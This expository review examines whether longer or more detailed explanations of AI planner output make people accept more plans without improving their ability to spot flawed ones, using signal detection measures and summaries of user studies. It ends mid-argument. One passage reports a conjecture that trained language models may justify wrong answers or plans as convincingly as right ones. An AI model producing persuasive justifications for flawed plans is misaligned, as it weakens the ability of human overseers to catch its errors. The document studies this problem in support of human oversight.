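# Whether more detailed plan explanations raise trust without improving detection of planner errors

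## Plans, explanations and the difference between trust and error detection

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions in advance. A plan is an ordered set of actions meant to take a system from its present state to a goal. A planner is any system that produces plans, such as a search algorithm, a robot's software or a language model. Often a person has to approve the plan before it is carried out. For example, an operator might check the routes for a group of drones, or a warehouse manager might check the day's schedule. The interface can describe the plan in one line, or it can add several screens of steps, reasons and forecasts.

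Designers mostly add detail to help people judge plans better. But a long description may simply reassure people, leading them to approve more plans, both good and bad. Experiments can show which happens, but their results are easy to misread. People can report more trust in a planner without agreeing with it more often, or agree with it more often without making better decisions.

### A robot, two rooms and four balls

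Helmert's *An Introduction to PDDL* shows what a plan consists of through the example of a robot with two arms that has to carry four balls from one room to another. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for such problems. The initial state is a list of facts: the robot and all four balls are in the first room, and both arms are empty. The goal is a shorter list, which requires only that all four balls be in the second room, so the robot may finish anywhere.

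The robot can move, pick up a ball or drop one. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. To pick up a ball, the robot must be in the same room as the ball and have a free arm. Afterwards that arm holds the ball and is no longer free, and the ball no longer counts as being in the room. To drop a ball, the robot must be holding it. The ball is then in the same room as the robot, and the arm is free again. To move, the robot only has to be in the room it is leaving.

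The shortest plan has eleven actions. The robot picks up two balls, moves, drops both, moves back, picks up the other two, moves again and drops them. Carrying one ball at a time would take fifteen.

Anyone can check this plan by hand. Starting from the initial state, they confirm that each action's preconditions hold, update the facts after each action, and check whether the goal holds at the end. A planner error is a plan that the robot cannot carry out, that misses the goal, that uses more resources than necessary, or that relies on false information about the world. When a plan has hundreds of actions, or its initial state came from a faulty sensor, checking by hand is no longer enough, and the person relies on whatever explanation comes with the plan.

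### What "more detail" can mean

A short explanation of the robot's plan might read, "Carry the balls across, two at a time." There are at least four ways to make it longer, and they have very different effects on someone's ability to find a mistake.

One way to make an explanation more detailed is to use more words. "The robot will transport all of the balls from the room in which they are now located to the other room, taking them in pairs" is longer but adds no information about the plan. If people accept more plans after reading this version, new information can't be the reason.

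Another is to list finer steps, in this case all eleven actions. The pencil check needs this list because a missing return trip is visible there but not in the one-line version. The list also takes longer to read, and people don't necessarily use this much detail when they explain plans themselves. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) asked participants why the plans for a problem differ in quality from the plans for the same problem with an extra constraint. Participants answered with abstractions, which leave out details of the problem. This was a qualitative study of how people explain, so it doesn't show whether a listener would catch more errors with the details left out or put in.

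An explanation can also give more reasons, for example that the robot takes two balls per trip because it has two arms and because carrying one at a time would take four more actions. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reviews many systems that generate such reasons. WHY-Plan explains a robot's route by comparing objectives, such as when a somewhat shorter route exists but the chosen one is less crowded. XAI-Plan lets the user swap a different action into the plan and then compares the result with the planner's own version. Others cite the agent's beliefs or goals. A stated belief about the corridor is more useful to a sceptic, who can check it against the actual corridor, than a stated preference for quiet routes, which she can mostly only agree or disagree with.

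Finally, the explanation can add predictions and their uncertainty. The interface might forecast that the job will take four minutes, with a one in twenty chance that the robot drops a ball. The person can compare this forecast with what she knows, but it is also another claim that may be wrong.

An experiment that compares "short" with "long" explanations may have varied any one of these kinds of detail or all of them together. A result for one kind may not hold for another.

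### The three levels of agent transparency

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "agent transparency" for how far an interface shows an agent's aims, reasons and expected results. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, divides it into three levels, which are a standard classification in the field. The levels come from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, then understands what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next.

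- **Level 1** covers what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. On a map of unmanned vehicles this might be a dashed line along the proposed route.
- **Level 2** covers why: the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. One display that Chen and colleagues describe uses larger icons for vehicles that can arrive sooner and varies an icon's opacity with the vehicle's fitness for the task, so that the operator can see at a glance why the planner passed over the nearest one.
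- **Level 3** covers what the agent expects: predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions. Wide margins around a projected path would belong here.

For the robot with the balls, the list of eleven actions is level 1, the remark about two arms is level 2 and the four-minute forecast is level 3. One strength of the model is that it sorts explanations by content rather than length, so padding doesn't belong to any level.

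Chen and colleagues allow that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed actions and the projected outcome, without the reasoning. A later review of the research programme, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes the three levels as independent. But the experiments in that review usually add each level to the ones before it. In one study of a planner for unmanned vehicles, participants saw level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three. If people do best with all three, we can't tell from this design whether they needed everything or whether the predictions alone would have been enough.

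Chen and colleagues wrote that they did not expect trust to increase with transparency, a point that later summaries of the model can easily omit. If the planner is unreliable and the display makes this clear, people should trust it less. The designers want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the planner's actual reliability.

### Four things an experiment might measure

Stated trust is how willing people say they are, on a questionnaire, to rely on a planner. Acceptance is approving or following a plan, whether or not it is correct. The two are often correlated but can differ. Somebody short of time may approve plans from a planner she rates poorly because she has nothing better. Chen and colleagues make a related point about the reverse case, in which an operator consults no source except the agent but still tends not to carry out its suggestions.

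Confidence is narrower than trust. It is how sure a person is of a single judgment, such as that a plan will work. Someone may distrust the planner in general but be quite certain of today's plan because she has gone through it herself.

Error detection means rejecting or correcting flawed plans while still accepting sound ones. The definition includes accepting sound plans because a person who rejects every plan catches every error but is useless as a supervisor.

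Measuring error detection therefore requires both sound and flawed plans. Chen and colleagues classify the outcomes using signal detection theory, a psychological framework for judgments based on imperfect evidence. Accepting a sound suggestion is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting a flawed suggestion is a false alarm, which other researchers call overreliance, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. Chen and colleagues also list a fifth outcome, in which the operator overrides a bad plan but adjusts it incorrectly. A simple accept-or-reject score would not capture this outcome, which must be fairly common in planning because noticing that a route is wrong is much easier than finding the right one.

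### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose a reader forms an impression of how sound each plan is and accepts any plan that seems sound enough to pass a threshold. Sound plans make a better impression on average, but some flawed plans look better than some sound ones.

Two separate things, sensitivity and response bias, then determine which plans she accepts. Sensitivity is how well she tells sound plans from flawed ones, and in the model it is the distance between the average impressions the two groups make. Response bias is her general tendency to accept or reject plans, whatever their quality, and it corresponds to the height of the threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she accepts more sound plans and more flawed ones, but she gets no better at telling them apart.

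The formulas need only two percentages:

d' = z(share of sound plans accepted) − z(share of flawed plans accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of sound plans accepted) + z(share of flawed plans accepted)]

Here d' (read "d-prime") is sensitivity and c is response bias. The function z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25, 75% becomes about 0.67, and 40% becomes about −0.25. A d' of zero means that the person accepts flawed plans exactly as often as sound ones. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting plans, and a positive c towards rejecting them. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the mathematics and the methods of calculation. Some researchers treat the flaw as the signal and count a caught error as the hit, which reverses the sign of c but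 doesn't change d'.

In an invented experiment, people given short explanations accept 60% of sound plans and 40% of flawed ones. With long explanations, they accept 75% of sound plans and 57% of flawed ones. A researcher would see an improvement by looking only at the sound plans and a serious decline by looking only at the flawed ones. But d' is almost unchanged, at about 0.51 with short explanations and 0.50 with long ones. The long explanations have only lowered the threshold for accepting a plan, with c falling from 0 to about −0.43.

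By contrast, in a case where the long explanations do help, people accept 75% of sound plans and only 25% of flawed ones, and sensitivity rises to about 1.35. The table also includes a less obvious case, in which the long explanations merely make people wary.

| | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted | d' | c | Accuracy if 50% of plans are sound | Accuracy if 90% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
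| Short explanations | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Long, people more accepting | 75% | 57% | 0.50 | −0.43 | 59% | 72% |
| Long, people more wary | 43% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 59% | 46% |
| Long, a true gain | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

The wary readers catch three quarters of the flawed plans, as many as the readers who have improved, but they also reject more than half of the sound ones. Readers who are merely suspicious can therefore look skilled in a study that reports only how many errors people caught, as can credulous readers in a study that reports only agreement.

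The last two columns show why overall accuracy is a poor guide. When sound and flawed plans are equally common, making people more accepting only lowers accuracy from 60% to 59%. The same change raises accuracy from 60% to about 72% when 90% of the plans are sound, because out of 1,000 such plans, people accept 135 more sound ones and 17 more flawed ones. Someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would score 90%.

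Whether readers are better off accepting more plans depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With these numbers, the long explanations do more harm than good if accepting a flawed plan is more than about eight times as bad as rejecting a sound one. That is probably true for a convoy route through hostile territory, but may well be false for a delivery schedule. A shift in bias toward acceptance can be useful, particularly when the planner is much more reliable than its users believe, but it shouldn't be called error detection.

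### Do real people behave like this?

The invented sensitivity of 0.5 is a reasonable order of magnitude. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people received advice from an AI on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and deceptive hotel reviews. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was incorrect. Putting those two averages into the formulas gives a d' of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63, which means that people were only weakly able to tell good advice from bad and strongly tended to keep their own answer.

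That lean may not carry over to plans. Unlike a doctor who has already made a diagnosis, an operator looking at a forty-step route has probably not worked out an alternative of her own to defend, so her threshold could easily be on the other side of zero.

Berger and colleagues also examined 16 conditions, from four of the datasets, in which participants received some form of explanation. Across more than 50,000 decisions, they found no clear overall pattern in how explanations affected participants' sensitivity or their readiness to take advice. However, they compared explained with unexplained advice on yes-or-no questions, and longer explanations of plans could work differently.

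An experiment with 290 participants comes closer to the pattern in the table's second row. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some participants worked unaided, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others also saw an explanation and cues about the AI's uncertainty. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the threshold, c, did. Compared with unaided participants, c was 0.19 lower for people who saw only the recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw the explanation and cues.

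This result is suggestive, but it calls for caution for two reasons. The "signal" in this experiment was a theme in a word puzzle, so a lower threshold means that people were readier to say a theme was present, which is not the same as being readier to accept whatever the AI proposed. Each person also solved only ten puzzles in the test phase, so the estimates of individual sensitivity are rough, and the experiment could have missed a modest real difference.

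### The question and four answers to it

In these terms, the question is whether making a planner's explanation more detailed raises d' or only makes people more willing to accept its plans, lowering c and leaving d' unchanged.

One view is that more detail makes any plan look well thought out, so people accept more flawed plans as well as more sound ones. Many designers of transparent interfaces expect detail to help people reject flawed plans while still accepting sound ones, because it gives them reasons and predictions to compare with what they know. Others argue that a moderate amount of detail works best, since a reason or two prompts people to look again and anything more confuses or tires them. A fourth view is that ease of checking matters more than detail, so people catch errors when they can check a plan quickly and easily, however long the explanation is.

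## The view that detail wins acceptance for flawed plans

People who hold this view expect a longer explanation to lower c, so that readers approve more plans, without raising d'. Even a sensible reader who can't check a plan has to judge it by something else, and a full, orderly explanation looks like the work of a competent planner. But a flawed plan can come with an equally full and orderly explanation.

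Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the argument exact. After someone reads a convincing explanation, the odds that the plan is sound should be:

odds before reading × P(convincing explanation, if the plan is sound) / P(convincing explanation, if the plan is flawed)

Suppose 90% of a planner's plans are sound, so the odds that a given plan is sound are 9 to 1. If sound plans come with convincing explanations twice as often as flawed ones, a convincing explanation raises those odds to 18 to 1. If sound and flawed plans come with convincing explanations equally often, the odds stay at 9 to 1 however long the explanation is, and a reader would be mistaken to feel surer because of it.

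The two rates could easily be equal, because the explanation usually comes from the same source as the plan. If the robot that carries four balls between two rooms has a broken arm, but a faulty sensor reports that both arms work, the planner will still produce the eleven-action plan. It can add that the robot takes two balls per trip because it has two arms, and that the job will take four minutes. These details agree with each other and with the plan because they all depend on the same false report.

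### Longer explanations, surer readers

The most direct evidence about length comes from question answering. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. In the experiment on length, 179 participants each judged 40 answers. Some read multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 on academic subjects, and others read short trivia answers from GPT-4o. The researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

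Each answer could appear in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure"). The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short versions, the researchers told the model to use as few words as possible, which reduced the median to between 24 and 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and the model's stated certainty, without reasons, in about nine words. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the briefest version stated only that the model was sure the carts share the same velocity. The long version defined velocity, described the collision and argued against the other options.

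People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data are 25 times as likely if length makes a difference as if it makes none. People were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no reasons, with a Bayes factor above 100.

Adding a hundred words of reasons made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the versions without reasons. The Bayes factor for that difference was 0.23, so the data are about four times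 as likely if there is no real difference as if there is one. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these AUCs correspond to a d' of about 0.14 and 0.25.

The view predicts this pattern, but explanations had little chance of helping in this experiment because the participants knew too little about the subjects to use a revealing detail. Those who answered the multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5's help got 51% right, against 52% for the model alone. When participants overrode either model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

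The researchers also attached "sure" and "not sure" to right and wrong answers alike, which probably pulled the AUC toward the level of guessing for explanations of every length. In a companion experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, and the AUC was a little higher, at about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence had a much higher AUC, about 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

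Some of that information did reach people when the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only those cases and found that people told right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the ordinary explanations, although their own answers to the questions did not improve. A defender of the view should therefore limit it to added words and reasons, because accurate statements of uncertainty are also a kind of detail and seem to work differently.

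### Reasons for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without explanations. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented system named Theta, which was right on four of them. Theta gave either a one-sentence answer or an answer followed by a paragraph of supporting facts. Half of the answers also included links to sources. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so most participants had no reliable knowledge of their own.

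The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's. The values of d' and c are calculated from these percentages, with Theta's right answers standing in for sound plans and its wrong answers for flawed ones.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
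| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d' means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers infer that participants found the wrong answers more plausible. This did not surprise the researchers, who had deliberately chosen hard questions.

With or without sources, adding an explanation lowered c by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so people became readier to agree. It had no consistent effect on d', which rose slightly in one case and fell slightly in the other. The researchers' main statistical test found a clearly significant rise in agreement with right answers when no sources were given. They report no separate test for the rise from 78.2% to 82.8% on wrong answers. However, if explanations had sharpened people's judgment, their effect on agreement would have depended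 on whether Theta was right, and the researchers found no significant sign of this.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. An explanation that seems equally good whether the answer is right or wrong is no evidence that the answer is right, but the explanations still made people more likely to agree.

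Sources alone, by contrast, improved sensitivity, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. They also gave people something outside the answer to check it against. But when Theta also gave an explanation, agreement with wrong answers rose from 68.2% back up to 76.9%, undoing much of the reduction. Adding a persuasive paragraph to an interface that already lets people check answers may therefore make it worse.

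One result in the same experiment partly counts against the view. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which the researchers had not intended. In one, Theta placed more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People agreed with the self-contradictory responses 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. So some readers did notice the contradictions, and detail that exposes an error can help, but people still accepted these answers most of the time. Three questions are too few for a firm estimate.

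### Confidence in predicting a model

Someone who supervises a planner also needs to anticipate what it will do next. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this ability with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it, then predicted how the model would answer a slightly altered question. In a second phase, the volunteers could also read the model's explanation of its original answer.

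Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, more than a quarter of the scale's range, while accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about two more correct predictions per 100. Some volunteers' written comments show how an explanation can mislead. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. According to Hong and Roth, a plausible detail had replaced a simpler rule that would have given the right prediction.

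Hong and Roth conclude, more favourably, that explanations help people predict the model, though modestly and unevenly. Accuracy rose by six points on questions that spelled out some of the background facts and fell by two points on questions that GPT-3.5 wrote. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the extra confidence. With so few volunteers, a two-point change in accuracy could be a real improvement or chance. The result is best read as a warning that confidence can rise a lot while accuracy barely changes.

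### People who trusted flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied plans rather than answers. The 248 participants worked with a language-model agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and sub-steps, then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, and some could intervene while the agent carried them out.

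Before each plan went ahead, participants said whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. He and colleagues report how often this trust was "calibrated", meaning that people said yes to a plan with the top quality rating or no to any other plan. If nobody could edit a flawed plan, everyone without calibrated trust had trusted it, so a calibrated share of 11% would mean that 89% trusted the plan.

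The table applies this to the 127 people who could not edit the plans. In each pair, the first number is for people who left everything to the agent, and the second is for those who could intervene during execution.

| Task | Quality of the plan (1 to 5) | Trusted the plan | Execution was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% / 80% | 0% / 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% / 89% | 78% / 72% |
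| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% / 97% | 44% / 42% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% / 97% | 95% / 89% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% / 84% | 98% / 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% / 81% | 6% / 23% |

Between 79% and 97% of people trusted the flawed plans. The average was about 87% for both flawed and sound plans, which gives a d' of zero (no ability to tell the two apart) and a c of about −1.1 (a strong tendency to accept plans).

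Plans with low quality ratings did not always fail, though. The plan for the credit card bill earned only a 3, but the agent usually paid the bill correctly, so people who trusted that plan were often right. The currency plan failed most clearly. It put two transactions into one step, and the agent always left one out because it could perform only one action per step. Few readers would think of this limit unprompted, since it is peculiar to this agent. Even when the plans are scored by their results, however, participants trusted the failing plans too much. The success rate ranged from 0% to 98%, while trust never fell below 79%.

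The choice of tasks also complicates the comparison, because all three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier. Across the experiment, people who perceived more risk tended to trust the plan less. Some of the distrust of the flawed plans may therefore have been general caution about money and repairs, in which case people were even worse at spotting the flaws than they appear.

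He and colleagues varied how much people could intervene but kept the amount of detail the same. Everyone saw a long, structured plan, so the results don't show whether a one-line summary would have earned less trust. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much less capable than current models. The experiment does show that most readers can still accept a flawed plan when it is laid out in full. Letting people edit the plans did not help them distrust the flawed ones. One participant reported leaving most of the plans alone because "they looked fine".

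### Reasons for changing a route

*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) did vary the explanation, in an experiment on driving routes, which are simple plans. In the experiment, 90 people worked through 19 traffic problems. Each map showed an original route, an alternative that an AI supposedly recommended, and labels marking disruptions such as road closures. In 15 problems the disruption was on the original route, so the recommendation was right. In the other four it was elsewhere, so there was no reason to change route. The maps contained all the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

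One group saw only the map and the recommendation. The other also read what had caused the disruption, such as snowfall or an accident, and why the AI recommended switching, such as to avoid a traffic jam. The group that read these reasons followed wrong recommendations more often. The researchers used this as their measure of complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of an automated system. They had expected the reasons to reduce complacency by making it easier to notice when a recommendation didn't fit the situation.

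The same group reported being less inclined to hand work over to an AI when busy. From a questionnaire alone, the explanations would have appeared to make people more careful.

The content of the reasons may explain the result. Each wrong recommendation rested on a mistake about where the disruption was, while the added text mostly described what the disruption was and why a detour would be useful. "There has been an accident" can be true, but it is no reason to leave a road that the accident doesn't block. A reader who takes the sentence as an answer to "Should I change course?" may never look for the label on the map.

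This is the closest thing to a direct test on plans, but the effect may not generalize. The participants were unpaid, were told to decide as quickly as possible, and lost nothing by choosing badly. Each saw only four wrong recommendations. The researchers compared giving some reasons with giving none, so the study can't show the effect of lengthening an explanation. They had adapted the task from Wright and colleagues (2020), who found that a moderate amount of explanation reduced complacency.

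### How detail could persuade

One proposed mechanism is that readers treat length as a sign of competence. This shortcut has some basis, since people who can explain something at length usually know a fair amount about it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that their participants read superficially and relied on it. Longer explanations raised confidence in their experiment, but the reason is their inference, because the longer versions also had more content. They cite a closer test by Goldberg and colleagues (2023), who found that longer peer reviews seemed more persuasive even when the information was the same. A similar test for plans would compare "Carry the balls across, two at a time" with a padded version of the same sentence.

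The mere presence of a reason may also be enough to win acceptance. The researchers in the traffic experiment point to work on "mindless compliance", in which people go along with plausible-seeming information without thinking about it. They also cite Anaraky and colleagues (2020), whose participants followed a system's initial suggestions whatever justification came with them. If this is right, a worthless reason should work about as well as a good one, and most of the effect should come from the first sentence or two. The result from Steyvers and colleagues fits only partly, because people's confidence kept rising from the short explanations to the long ones.

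Fluency, meaning how easily a text reads, may also lead people to accept flawed plans. Kim and colleagues mention it as one of the superficial cues that people may use when they don't engage with an explanation. None of the studies discussed here varied fluency while holding the content constant, so its role remains a guess. Padding usually makes a text harder to read. If padded explanations still won more acceptance, fluency could not be the reason.

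A detailed explanation may also make readers think they understand the planner better than they do. They follow each sentence and conclude that they could now predict what the planner will do. Hong and Roth's result looks like this, since confidence rose a lot and accuracy hardly at all. But they did not ask participants how well they thought they understood the model, and the order of the phases could explain part of the change. An experimenter could test the idea on a plan by asking people to rate their understanding and then to explain, for example, why the robot can't skip the trip back to the first room.

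The idea that explanations make people feel less need to check has been measured most directly. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask if there was no explanation, compared with 27.6% if there was one. The drop was about as large when Theta was right, from 71.4% to 28.2%. People also clicked on the sources for wrong answers a little less often when there was an explanation (22.1% versus 27.9%), though the overall effect of explanations on clicking fell just short of statistical significance.

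Even so, these figures don't prove that people accepted wrong answers because they had stopped checking. The explanations may have given them information they would otherwise have asked for. In the traffic experiment, reading reasons made no difference to people's self-reported tendency to neglect monitoring, though that questionnaire was about AI in general rather than the routes they were shown.

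Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may favour language model explanations that are more convincing than they should be. Developers train many models on human ratings of their responses, and the paper notes that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Steyvers and colleagues also conjecture that once a model has selected an answer, it generates whatever text makes that answer look most likely. If so, a planner built on such a model would justify its bad plans as fluently as its good ones. Their experiments did not test either hypothesis.

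### Are answers to questions a fair guide to plans?

Much of this evidence concerns answers to questions, and a critic could object that plans are easier to judge. A reader who doesn't know how many people live in Brazil can't check an answer by reading another paragraph about South America, because she has to take each new claim on trust. But a reader with a plan's full list of actions can, at least in principle, check it by hand. Extra detail might therefore help operators in a control room even if it doesn't help participants in a trivia experiment.

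The objection is valid but limited. Kim and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues tested people on questions that they mostly could not answer themselves, so these experiments can't rule out that detail sometimes helps people who are able to check. But people who are able to check don't always do so. People accepted Theta's claim about Brazil even though the figures that disproved it were in the same paragraph. In the traffic experiment, the people who read reasons followed more wrong recommendations, even though they had the map in front of them.

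Plans also have features that could make the problem worse. Checking forty actions takes much longer than comparing two population figures, so a reassuring explanation saves the reader of a plan more effort. A common flaw in plans is an omission, like the missing currency transaction, which is hard to notice in a long list because none of the listed steps has to look wrong.

The objection is stronger when the readers are experts. None of these five studies tested professionals on plans from their own work, and the participants had little or nothing at stake. He and colleagues paid a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. A dispatcher who knows the roads and has to answer for a late ambulance may read the same explanation differently.

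## The view that detail helps people reject bad plans

Human factors researchers who study operators of unmanned vehicles mostly expect detailed explanations to help operators reject bad plans, because an operator and a planner have different information. Suppose a planner sends a vehicle the long way round because of a constraint that no longer matters. An operator who sees only the route has no reason to object to it. If the display also lists the constraints behind the route, she can spot the outdated one, perhaps because she has read an intelligence report that the planner can't use. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* makes roughly this argument.

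On this view, explanations of flawed plans often reveal the flaw, so sound plans are more likely than flawed ones to come with convincing explanations. By Bayes' rule, a convincing explanation is then evidence that the plan is sound. If an explanation states that the ball-carrying robot has two working arms, most readers will be reassured, but a technician who saw one arm break that morning will know what is wrong with the plan. The view therefore predicts that detail raises d' when the operator has independent information to check it against.

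### The operator's task

Researchers usually test this prediction at a simulated control station, where the operator has to choose between two plans. In the version that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, each mission went as follows:

1. A map showed an area to search and two vehicles that could go there, along with their routes.
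2. An automated aid, the Recommender, named the vehicle it had scored higher as Plan A and the other as Plan B.
3. The participant compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Each mission gave these three qualities different weights, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's figures if they lay on its path.
4. The participant had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B.
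5. The screen then showed whether the Recommender and the participant had been right.

Suppose travel time carries 80% of the weight. The ground vehicle needs 20 minutes and the aerial vehicle 24, but rain on the ground vehicle's path adds 10 minutes. The aerial vehicle is then the better choice, and a Recommender that doesn't account for the rain will recommend the ground vehicle.

This task gives participants everything they need to work out the right answer, unlike the trivia questions in the experiments on language models. It is also easier than supervising a real planner, because participants choose between only two plans and can identify the right one by rejecting the wrong one. Real operators seldom have a corrected plan to compare with the flawed one.

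### Managing several vehicles at once

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants act as operators directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant used three displays with increasing levels of agent transparency. One display showed the basic plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also included predictions and their uncertainty. The displays presented this information through text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map.

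Participants performed best with the fullest display. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, their trust was also best calibrated with that display, meaning that they followed the agent when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. They reported more trust in the agent's ability to suggest and make decisions, and they neither took longer nor felt a heavier workload. If people both accepted more good recommendations and rejected more bad ones, d' rose, as the view predicts. But the review does not give the two rates, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from catching errors.

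Stowers and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a changed layout and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Even the barest display included the agent's reasoning; the next added predictions, and the fullest added uncertainty. Participants again performed best with the fullest display, without a heavier workload, and reported more trust in the agent's ability to analyse information. This time they also took longer to respond with fuller displays, which suggests they were reading the additions.

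The same research programme found that detail can improve people's understanding of an agent. Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) had participants watch for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. When the display included the robot's predictions as well as its reasoning, participants understood its actions and anticipated its future state better. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain. This result is more encouraging than Hong and Roth's, whose volunteers became much surer of their predictions about a language model but hardly more accurate. However, people can understand what a robot is about to do without noticing that it is a mistake.

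### Better judgment that caught no more errors

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft reported separate rates for right and wrong recommendations. Each of their 131 undergraduate participants completed 100 missions with less detail and 100 with more. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions, and participants knew it was "only reasonably reliable".

The less detailed display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each quality. The more detailed display also labelled one vehicle "better" and the other "poorer" on each quality, and used bar graphs to show how the Recommender had calculated its scores. A rain symbol above a bar showed how many points the Recommender had added or subtracted for rain. If the Recommender had failed to account for rain, the symbol was absent and the bar was the wrong length.

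| | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d' | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in the second row. (The values of d' and c are averages of each participant's scores, so they differ slightly from what the formulas give for the percentages in the table.) Out of 100 missions, people given more detail accepted about four more right recommendations and rejected almost the same number of wrong ones.

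With more detail, people became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but their threshold for accepting recommendations also fell, so they didn't reject more of the wrong ones. If the threshold had stayed the same, the improvement would have raised the rejection rate for wrong recommendations to about 77%.

So the experiment supports the claim that detail improves d', a measure of how well people tell good plans from bad ones, but not the claim that detail helps people reject bad plans. Trust rose alongside both d' and people's tendency to agree.

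Wrong advice still seems to have made participants' choices somewhat worse. In practice missions, without any recommendation, they chose the better vehicle about 83% of the time. When the Recommender was wrong, they chose it only 72% or 73% of the time, with or without the extra detail. This comparison is rough because the missions with wrong recommendations may have been harder. But there is no sign that a full account of the Recommender's calculations protected people from its mistakes.

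### Were people right to agree more often?

A defender of the view can reply that the lower threshold was itself an improvement. In the signal detection model, the threshold that does the least harm is:

best c = −ln(odds that a plan is sound × cost of rejecting a sound plan / cost of accepting a flawed one) / d'

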